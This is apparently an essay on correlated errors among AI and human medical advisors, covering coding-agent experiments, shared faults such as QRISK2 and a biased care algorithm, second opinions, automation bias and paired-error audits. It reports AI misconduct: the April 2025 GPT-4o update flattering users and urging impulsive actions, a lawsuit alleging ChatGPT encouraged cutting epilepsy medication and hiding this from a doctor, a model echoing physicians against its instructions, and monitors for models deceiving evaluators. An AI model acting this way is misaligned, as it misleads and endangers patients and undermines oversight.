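In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 software experiment with AI coding tools in place of students. They gave the tools the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million tests that followed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

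That is only 3.7 times the independent rate, compared with ten times for the students' programs. But the count treats a test that two programs fail the same as one that many fail. The 21 AI programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed exactly the same tests. In 87 of those 121, the programs came from different coding tools. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

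Students who shared a mistake repeated it in full less often than the AI programs did. For example, two students made the same mistake about points on a straight line but handled the rest of the problem differently, so one program failed on 231 tests because of it and the other on only 37.

Combining the AI programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of the gain came from outvoting unusually bad programs. One program failed 10,469 times alone, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting did little about mistakes that most of a group shared. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on about 416 tests each on average, about as often as a single program with the common mistake. Similarly, a patient who compares several models' answers would be well protected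 from an error peculiar to one model, but not from an error that the models share.

### How much of the overlap comes from hard questions

Even unrelated advisors will inevitably make some of the same errors. Suppose every model answers the easy half of a set of questions correctly and gets 40% of the hard half wrong, for an overall error rate of 20%. If two models err independently on the hard questions, both are wrong on 16% of those, or 8% of all questions. That is twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent across the whole set. The error correlation is 0.25, due entirely to the difference in difficulty between the questions.

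Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that this could account for much of what earlier researchers found. (Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan on the hiring theorem.) They reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with a method from the design of school exams called item response theory. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that model j answers item i correctly as

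Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates able models from weaker ones. The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong options that are especially tempting. Kim and colleagues' figure of one third assumed that all the wrong options were equally tempting.

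Once the method accounted for ability and difficulty, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This challenges the conclusion of Goel and colleagues that difficulty did not explain their trend, which they drew after finding models only slightly more similar on harder questions.

Jo and colleagues themselves point out a problem with this explanation. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' answers alone. If every model has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions that expose the gap look very hard, and the method attributes the models' failures to the difficulty of the questions instead of to the shared gap.

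Jo and colleagues first analysed OpenAI's models alone, which seemed to have almost no excess correlation even though they probably share designs and training data. Excess correlation appeared among the same models when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that predicted people's incomes. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed account of difficulty and ability can explain any pattern of joint errors, leaving no excess correlation. Finding no excess correlation therefore means little unless the models are varied and there is good reason to accept the account of difficulty.

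The two leaderboards led to different conclusions. The 71 or so models on one are mostly proprietary and may be too similar for the method to distinguish a hard question from a shared weakness. The other has hundreds of models from many contributors. Even after allowing for question difficulty, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models there, which matched who had built the models and how, rather than strengths in particular subjects. At least some of the correlation there therefore seems to come from the models' common origins.

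Whatever causes the overlap, a second model is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The cause matters when a patient is deciding whether to see a doctor instead, because questions that are hard for models may be easy for people. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2024) compared 16 models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. A model's correctness on each question had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.58 with another model's, but only 0.09 to 0.13 with how well human candidates had done. These models are also out of date, and exam candidates are not experienced doctors. The correlation of about 0.3 in Zöller and colleagues' cases suggests that doctors and models may overlap more in diagnosing patients than in answering exam questions.

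In both studies, though, models resembled each other more than they resembled people. How hard a case is for models is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for doctors. When several models fail on a case that is also hard for doctors, the patient probably needs more tests or a specialist, but an ordinary appointment may be enough if the case is hard only for models.

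## Whether a shared error is found and corrected sooner

Supporters of a shared advisor can concede that its mistakes repeat but argue that one repair fixes every copy, whereas a thousand doctors who each make a different mistake need a thousand corrections. The shared advisor may also be easier to inspect, as Hedden and Raghavan remarked of discrimination by a single hiring algorithm. Sceptics reply that someone must notice a fault before anyone can repair it. Only someone who can compare the advice with what later happened to the people who followed it can see the pattern in a repeated mistake.

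### How many outcomes reveal a shared error

Suppose 2% of people with a certain kind of abdominal pain normally develop a serious complication, and a model's bad advice raises this to 6%. An auditor who knows the normal rate follows up some of the people who took the advice. The usual formula for how many she needs is

n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the raised one. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% *power*). With rates of 2% and 6%, n is about 140. An exact calculation, which suits such small counts better, gives about 170.

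If 30,000 users a week describe this kind of pain to a popular chatbot, 140 of them do so in less than an hour. A doctor who sees it twenty times in a career would expect 0.4 complications after good advice and 1.2 after bad advice, and could not tell from so few cases whether the advice was good or bad.

The auditor needs far more outcomes if she doesn't know which type of case to check. Suppose this kind of pain accounts for 1% of all health consultations, and she monitors only the overall complication rate. Bad advice raises that rate from 2% to 2.04%, and she would need about 970,000 outcomes to detect the change. She could instead check 1,000 case types separately. But with so many tests, she would have to set a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and would need nearly 500 outcomes for each type, or about half a million in all.

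Having more users helps the auditor find the error sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before she finds it. Suppose she learns what happened to only one patient in 1,000. About 140,000 people must then receive the bad advice before she has her 140 outcomes, and 4% of them, or 5,600, suffer a complication they would otherwise have avoided. With ten times as many users, she would have those outcomes in a tenth of the time, but 5,600 people would still have been harmed. If she could follow up every patient, the number harmed would be five or six.

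If doctors' scattered mistakes raised the complication rate by the same amount, the auditor could detect this from 140 outcomes too. But no single fault would explain the excess. She might find that one doctor had skipped an examination, another had misread a scan and a third had been too tired to ask about fever. A checklist might lower the rate, but every doctor would have to adopt it.

### Why consumer chats rarely supply the outcomes

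Someone with abdominal pain asks a chatbot for advice, then either recovers or ends up in an emergency department. The hospital knows the outcome and the developer has the conversation, but usually nobody has both. The patient may never connect the advice to the outcome, and the doctor may not ask about it. Users can rate an answer, but they usually do so straight away, when false reassurance still feels helpful. The few who return later to complain are not typical, so their complication rate is a poor guide to everyone else's.

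The medical records that some American users have connected to ChatGPT could fill part of this gap, but only if someone analyses them for this purpose. The effects of financial advice are easier to trace, since economists could estimate how the Chilean pension firm's emails affected markets from fund flows and share prices.

### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

Even a health service that keeps detailed records can miss a shared error for years. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and English family doctors used it to help decide whom to offer statins. The company TPP had built it into SystmOne, its medical records software. In NHS England's letter to the affected practices, *In full*, Geddes explained that TPP had found errors in April 2016 and that scores since 2009 might be wrong.

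SystmOne and QRISK2 used different sets of codes for diagnoses. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the calculator lacked some codes and that others had been mistranslated. TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Some scores were too high and others too low.

Most of the errors were small, and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low. TPP expected that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their doctor again. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, had earlier reported that practices were receiving lists of about 20 patients per partner who might need to start or stop statins, and that the first lists went back only to October 2015.

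The repair itself was fairly quick. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reported on May 12 that doctors had been told to stop using the calculator in SystmOne, and by June 9 the MHRA had confirmed the fix. TPP then recalculated the scores and sorted patients into four groups by urgency. The first group included people not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. The health service also arranged to trace patients who had moved to practices with different software. Nobody could have drawn up such a list of affected patients if thousands of doctors had each misjudged heart risk in their own way.

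The damage was harder to undo for patients who had started statins because of a wrong score. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, so doctors could not work out what their untreated scores would have been. Geddes suggested in the letter that these patients could choose to stay on statins or try stopping.

Finding this fault from patients' outcomes would have been slow. If a group's true risk was 12% and its calculated risk was 9%, an auditor would have needed to follow about 770 patients for ten years to detect the difference. Comparing a single affected patient's result with a correct one would have exposed the error much faster. Correct results were available all along from the online version of QRISK2, and from the SystmOne version when a doctor cleared it and typed in the details by hand.

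### An error that passed the usual check

A developer with plenty of outcome data can still miss a fault by checking the wrong outcomes. American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. Industry estimates suggest that these algorithms together assess roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

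The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they faced more barriers to getting care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that selecting equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

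Anyone who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong, because the predictions were about equally accurate for both races. The Society of Actuaries had assessed ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Doctors who reviewed the algorithm's suggestions also corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked patients at random from each band of scores.

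Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had the algorithm's scores for nearly 50,000 patients at one academic hospital, along with the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. Their data began in 2013 and the algorithm was still in use in 2019, so the fault probably lasted at least six years.

Once the researchers had found the error, it helped that one company made the algorithm. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company changed the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the improved version had not yet reached hospitals when the paper was published.

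Regulators also knew whom to approach. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that two New York state departments wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth the day after publication. They asked the company to show that the algorithm was not racially biased or to stop using it.

### An update that lasted less than a week

OpenAI found a fault in ChatGPT much faster in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made it too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear from user feedback and internal monitoring. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce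 the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. That is an upper limit on how many people encountered the fault, since not all of them used this model during those five days. English practices tried to find affected patients, but neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions any similar effort to find people who had acted on the bad advice.

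The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in automated tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreeableness and released it.

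| Fault | People exposed | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 260,000–270,000 patients | About 7 years | TPP found coding errors | About 2 months, then patient reviews |
| Care-management algorithm | Unknown; similar tools assess about 200 million a year | At least 6 years | Researchers compared scores with illness | Bias fell 84% in an experiment |
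| GPT-4o update | Up to 500 million weekly users | About 5 days | User feedback and internal monitoring | Previous version restored in about a day |

Users could see the flattery in the answers and compare them with answers from a week earlier. The two older faults gave neither clue. A heart-risk score of 9% looks as plausible as one of 12%, and there was no sudden change to make a doctor suspicious.

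Bad medical advice from a chatbot will often resemble the slower cases. To someone without medical training, waiting a day or two with worsening asthma may sound sensible. But the Mount Sinai researchers found that mistake without following up any patients, because they used test cases with agreed answers. ChatGPT Health failed the case of the suffocating woman 84% of the time, so running that case twice would have a 97% chance of exposing the problem. The result also applies to everyone using that version, whereas a test of one doctor is much weaker evidence about the next.

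Such tests find only the faults that someone has thought to look for, and an update can make their results outdated. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. The April update reached all its users in two days, so a new error can spread about as fast as a fix.

### How long clinicians take to abandon a practice

Clinicians usually take far longer to change course. In *The slow de‐implementation of non‐evidence‐based treatments in low back pain hospital care*, Coenen, de Wind and colleagues (2022) followed five treatments in Dutch hospitals from 1991 to 2018. They measured how long each treatment's use took to fall by 84% after the first major review or guideline against it. They chose 84% because a standard theory of how new ideas spread classes the last 16% of people to adopt one as laggards.

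Surgery to remove disc material in patients with a narrowed spinal canal took 17 years to fall that far, bed rest for back pain with no clear cause took 18, and spinal fusion took 19. Invasive pain treatment and bed rest for a slipped disc had not fallen that far by 2018. The researchers counted hospital admissions as bed rest, so part of the decline in bed rest may reflect a general move away from keeping patients in hospital.

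The Dutch periods are not directly comparable with the seven years that the QRISK2 fault lasted, because they start when the evidence became available, whereas nearly all of the seven years passed before TPP found the fault. TPP's repair took about two months from discovery, and OpenAI's took about two days. The evidence is therefore much stronger that a shared advisor's errors are repaired sooner once found than that they are found sooner.

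However, clinicians do not always wait for decisive evidence. In *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied two drugs that American doctors use to treat anaemia in people with kidney disease. A trial in 1998 had raised concerns about using such drugs to reach high haemoglobin levels, and two more trials followed in 2006. In October 2009, a large trial called TREAT found that using one of the two drugs, darbepoetin, in this way increased the risk of stroke without reducing deaths or heart and kidney problems.

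By then, the share of commercially insured patients receiving darbepoetin had already fallen from 12% in January 2007 to 8%. After TREAT, its use did not fall faster in any of the three insurance groups studied, although use of the other drug did. When the US Food and Drug Administration revised its safety warning in June 2011, darbepoetin use dropped immediately, but only by about 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Some doctors had evidently acted on the early warnings, while others kept prescribing darbepoetin after the strongest evidence appeared.

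When doctors adopt new advice slowly and unevenly, the patients of those who never adopt it can at least serve as a comparison group. When a developer updates an AI model overnight, there is no such group unless the developer keeps some users on the old version.

### Reporting harm from AI health advice

Health services could learn of some failures through existing systems for reporting harm from medicines and devices. In the UK, patients and professionals can report such harm to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, a law firm's summary of evidence given to a national commission on AI regulation, notes that the scheme already covers medical devices that use AI but many clinicians do not know this. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) adds that respondents described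 under-reporting and inconsistent reports.

General chatbots may fall outside this system, because UK law treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Minutes of the National AI Commission's third meeting list oversight of AI systems sold directly to consumers as one of the four main discussion topics.

The Commission published its recommendations in September 2026. According to the Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), they include continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use and public access to safety information. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) adds that new tools should reach patients in stages. If only 1% of users receive a new version at first, a fault can harm only that 1% while the developer checks the results. But OpenAI also tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and those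 users liked it, so a staged release helps only if the developer measures the right thing. The recommendations are not yet rules, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) states that a cross-government response will follow separately.

Specialists in France who monitor drug side effects have started to examine adverse drug reactions that followed the use of generative AI (Barus, de Canecaude et al., 2026, *When generative AI goes off the rails*). Such reports can connect a piece of advice to its outcome, which developers usually can't do. They don't show how many other people received the same advice and came to no harm, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for measuring how often a model fails.

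Lawsuits have similar limits and usually take longer. Lü (2026), in *31-Year-Old Engineer Dies After Following ChatGPT's Advice to Cut Medication* (in Chinese), reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a Seattle engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT advised her on reducing her anti-seizure medication, kept reassuring her when she described physical symptoms, and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and her body contained about a fifth of the minimum effective level of the drug. OpenAI responded that she had used an earlier model and that newer ones are better at recognising emergencies. A court may therefore spend years examining a fault in a model that has already been replaced, without establishing whether its successor shares it.

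Lü contrasts the case with two monitoring systems that OpenAI and Anthropic described two days after the parents sued. OpenAI's system checks for models that deceive evaluators or act without authorisation. Anthropic uses its model Claude to review Claude's own conversations, mainly to identify users with harmful aims, and this catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Neither system is designed to detect confident but wrong medical advice to an ordinary user.

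## Whether a second opinion still catches the first mistake

A patient whom an AI model has wrongly reassured may still ask for a second opinion. It will help only if the second advisor gets right the cases that the first gets wrong. When two advisors are each wrong with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that the second is right, given that the first is wrong, is

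(1 − p)(1 − ρ).

If two advisors each err with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing this by p gives the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong, so the second is right in the remaining (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of those cases. If the errors are independent, the second advisor corrects the first at a rate equal to its overall accuracy, 1 − p. A correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of those corrections, however accurate the advisors are.

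The table shows the formula's results for advisors who are each wrong 10% of the time. The correlations between models come from tests by Begin and colleagues, who asked small models about popular misconceptions. The figure for physicians comes from the written cases that Zöller and colleagues studied. Because the tests were so different, the percentages are only a rough guide.

| Second opinion after a model's mistake | ρ | Chance that it is right |
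|---|---|---|
| An advisor with independent errors | 0 | 90% |
| A physician working without AI | about 0.3 | about 63% |
| A different model | 0.40 | 54% |
| The same model again | 0.68 | 29% |

### Asking the same model again

The correlation of 0.68 is an average over four models. At that level, ten copies of a model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.59 between copies of Llama and 0.83 between copies of Mistral, so ten copies of Mistral were equivalent to less than 1.2.

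A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy had dropped from 69% to 62%. The copies disagreed more often partly because they made new mistakes, so some of the extra independence was useless.

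Training can also raise the correlation between copies. Developers often finish a model by showing it pairs of answers and adjusting it to favour the one that a judge preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of an open model, Tulu 3, from before and after this step. In the largest version they tested, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, but the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75. By the formula above, someone who asked once would get a wrong answer 22% of the time instead of 32%, but the chance of getting two wrong answers when asking twice would fall only from 20% to 18%.

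Asking a model to reconsider can make it less accurate. When Begin and colleagues had a model revise its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. But giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy, which is nearly as good as using different models.

### Asking a different model

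If a patient wants to consult only AI, switching models raises the chance of a correct second opinion from 29% to 54% in the table. Begin and colleagues also found that mixing copies of Llama with copies of Qwen, a model from another developer, made ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones instead of 1.4.

Larger commercial models may share more errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the pairs. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, slightly below Spiro's figure of 1.3.

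But this measure makes the models look more alike than they are. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and two perfect forecasters both say 30%. If it happens, both are 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 30 points too high. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro's 0.77 therefore reflects both shared misjudgements and unpredictable outcomes.

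Some of the errors were clearly misjudgements. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had about half the squared error of the best model, although these users could follow the news and the models could not. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models choose the same wrong answers more often, so switching between today's leading models may help less than it did in Begin and colleagues' tests.

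### Asking a clinician who uses AI

A doctor can examine the patient and may know things the patient never told the chatbot. But the table's figure for physicians is based on them working without AI, and many now use it.

In early 2026, 72% of doctors surveyed for the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* used at least one AI application in their practice. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes doctors who were unsure which applications their practice offered.) Much of this use was for paperwork, but 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to help with diagnosis. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that by November, more than half of US physicians surveyed by the company Doximity were using AI daily.

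One especially common tool is OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' questions about medical research and treatment. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, published in October 2026. The number using OpenEvidence each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Hughes (2026) reported on December 4, in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, that the company was offering hospitals free system-wide deployment, which will probably increase its use further.

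*OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for Swiss doctors, reports that between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions, depending on specialty, were outside their own field, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer. The study did not measure how often the answers were wrong, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

As a tool spreads, the chance that a patient's first and second opinions both rely on it grows faster than the share of doctors who use it. If half of all doctors consult the same tool about a certain kind of case, a patient who sees two of them has a one in four chance that both have used it. If 80% consult it, the chance is nearly two in three. A patient who asks ChatGPT and then sees a doctor who uses OpenEvidence is consulting two different products, but the patient and doctor may not realise that they have both asked an AI. In the American Medical Association's survey,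 29% of physicians said that no patient had told them about using AI, while 30% thought that most of their patients probably used it.

### How often doctors accept wrong advice

A shared tool weakens a second opinion only if doctors accept its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they chose, alongside ordinary references. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about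 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given sound advice scored 84.9% and the group given some wrong advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the other, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

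Those differences may understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the scores cover all six cases and the harm was confined to the three with errors, wrong advice lowered performance on those three by about 28 to 37 points. But no group worked without AI, so the trial compared wrong advice with right advice. Some physicians might have missed the same diagnoses without any advice, and for them the difference reflects help they did not get rather than harm from being misled.

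*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The suggestions did not come from a working system, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to apparent AI advice in general. A real product's reputation might make them more or less trusting.

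Using an AI can make a doctor more accurate overall but less likely to catch the mistake when the same AI has already misled a patient. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients, and a doctor working alone is wrong for 20%, whether or not the model is right. With the model's help, the doctor is wrong for 10% of patients when the model is right and 50% when it is wrong. The doctor's overall error rate falls from 20% to 14%. But among patients the model gets wrong, the doctor's error rate rises from 20% to 50%, so the share of all patients whom both get wrong rises from 2% to 5%.

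A trial in real clinics found less sign of such influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. An algorithm trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the physicians' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not directly adopt the chatbot's output. But if a chatbot is usually right, the notes may look much the same whether or not physicians copy it. A better test would compare only the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

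### When the model sees the doctor's answer first

A model can also copy a doctor. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The model was supposed to analyse each case independently, then compare its conclusions with the physician's. Twenty-seven physicians could read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then gave the model both the case and their answer.

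The 43 physicians scored 75% before they consulted the model and 82% afterwards. The other 27, who saw its analysis first, scored 85%, and the model alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. But the second group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to explain by chance.

Everett and colleagues then examined 29 cases from each group to see whether the model's list of five diagnoses included all three of the physician's. The list included all three in 48% of cases when the model had seen the physician's answer and in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model's answers sometimes followed the physician's even though its instructions were to disregard them.

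The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and each group had only 29 cases. Repeating a diagnosis is also harmless if the diagnosis is right, and the model could still list two others. The groups also differed in that physicians who went second could have copied the model. That should have made the lists in their group more alike, but the overlap there was only 3%.

A physician who finds all three of her diagnoses on the model's list may take this as confirmation. Nearly all participants said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their own list. A patient who asks a chatbot whether her doctor is right to suspect gallstones may likewise get a less independent answer than if she describes only her symptoms.

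One of the two opinions in each group was not independent, because the physicians in one group could see the model's answer and the model in the other could see the physicians'. A hospital could keep both opinions independent by having the physician write down a diagnosis and the model analyse the case separately before comparing the two. But this might lower average performance if, as in this trial, physicians make better decisions when they see the model's analysis first. Seeing it first probably helped because the model was more accurate than the physicians. Qazi and colleagues' results show the risk of relying on a model when it is wrong.

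### Whether AI errors have spread to human forecasters

Spiro looked for signs that people outside an experiment had absorbed AI errors. The test used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the users' last combined forecast before November 1 with their first after February 1, 2023. The forecasts had moved slightly toward those of the three AI models. But they had also moved toward what eventually happened, and the models' forecasts often pointed the same way. To separate the two influences, Spiro fitted the equation

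Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + ε,

where Δ is the change in the users' forecast, R is the distance from their earlier forecast to the outcome, and D is the distance from their earlier forecast to the models'. The term ε covers whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023. When the models' forecast was 10 points higher than the users', the users moved up by about a quarter of a point more than the outcome alone would explain. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate. Spiro calculates that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of 0.023.

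Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, who may be less likely to defer to AI. The timing is a greater weakness, because some of the later forecasts may date from two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people regularly consulted it and none of the three models in the study existed. The result is therefore weak evidence about clinicians who now use AI every day.

Spiro also found that Metaculus users' average errors across five subjects before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. For example, both overestimated the chances of technological events by about 25 percentage points, while their average errors on geopolitics were much smaller. Models may therefore have learned some of their errors from human writing. If so, a second opinion from someone who has never used AI may still repeat a model's mistake. With only five subjects, though, the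 resemblance could be a coincidence.

### Auditing clinicians and a model together

A hospital does not have to guess how often its clinicians and a model fail on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that it measure this before adopting the model. Their *paired-error audit* works as follows:

1. Clinicians write down a diagnosis and plan for each of a set of the hospital's own cases, without seeing the model's answer.
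2. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information.
3. Evaluators check both answers against a standard that they chose beforehand.
4. They sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong.
5. They compare the double-fault rate with the rate they would expect from independent errors, overall and for different kinds of case. The hospital then applies limits that it set in advance.
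6. They repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. The first round shows how many mistakes the model could correct, but not how often clinicians would accept its corrections or its errors.

The paper gives an invented example with 1,000 cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). Both are actually wrong in 1.5% of cases, and this double-fault rate is 2.1 times the independent rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject any model for which this ratio is above 1.2, which would rule out this model.

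That limit seems too strict. The error correlation in the example is only about 0.10, and the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong. If the errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. A hospital that rejected the model over those eight cases would give up the chance to correct the other 80. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, a second opinion can be well worth having even when joint failures are much more common than chance would predict. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a separate, tighter limit for cases in which a mistake could cause serious harm, which is easier to justify.

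The 80 corrections also depend on someone recognising that the model is right. When the clinician and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would have an independent second clinician review the case. In the example, exactly one of them is right in 140 cases. If the second clinician also has a 9.5% error rate and errs independently, about 13 of those cases would end in a wrong diagnosis. Adding the 15 shared errors gives 28 mistakes, compared with 95 for the first clinician alone. The real number would probably be higher, because cases that cause disagreement tend to be hard. It would be higher still if the second clinician consulted the same model.

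An audit of 1,000 cases is enough to reject the model in the example, but showing that a model is safe by this standard takes far more. At the example's error rates, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would both be wrong in about seven of 1,000 cases. But to be confident that the true rate was below the limit, the hospital would have to find no more than two shared errors in those 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits, compared with 60% of 20,000-case audits.

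At ten minutes per case, an audit of 20,000 cases would take more than 3,300 hours. Amoei and colleagues would also require a new audit after any major change to the model, which they admit will be hardest when developers update their products often. They know of no hospital that has published these four counts for its own clinicians and a fixed version of a model it uses. The audit would be even harder to arrange for someone who asks ChatGPT at home and then sees a family doctor, because usually nobody has both answers.

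## Which calibration failures matter most when the advisor is shared

Nobody can run a 20,000-case audit for every mistake a model might make, so hospitals and developers have to decide which faults to look for first. One way is to estimate how much harm each fault is likely to do:

harm = n × e × f × u × s.

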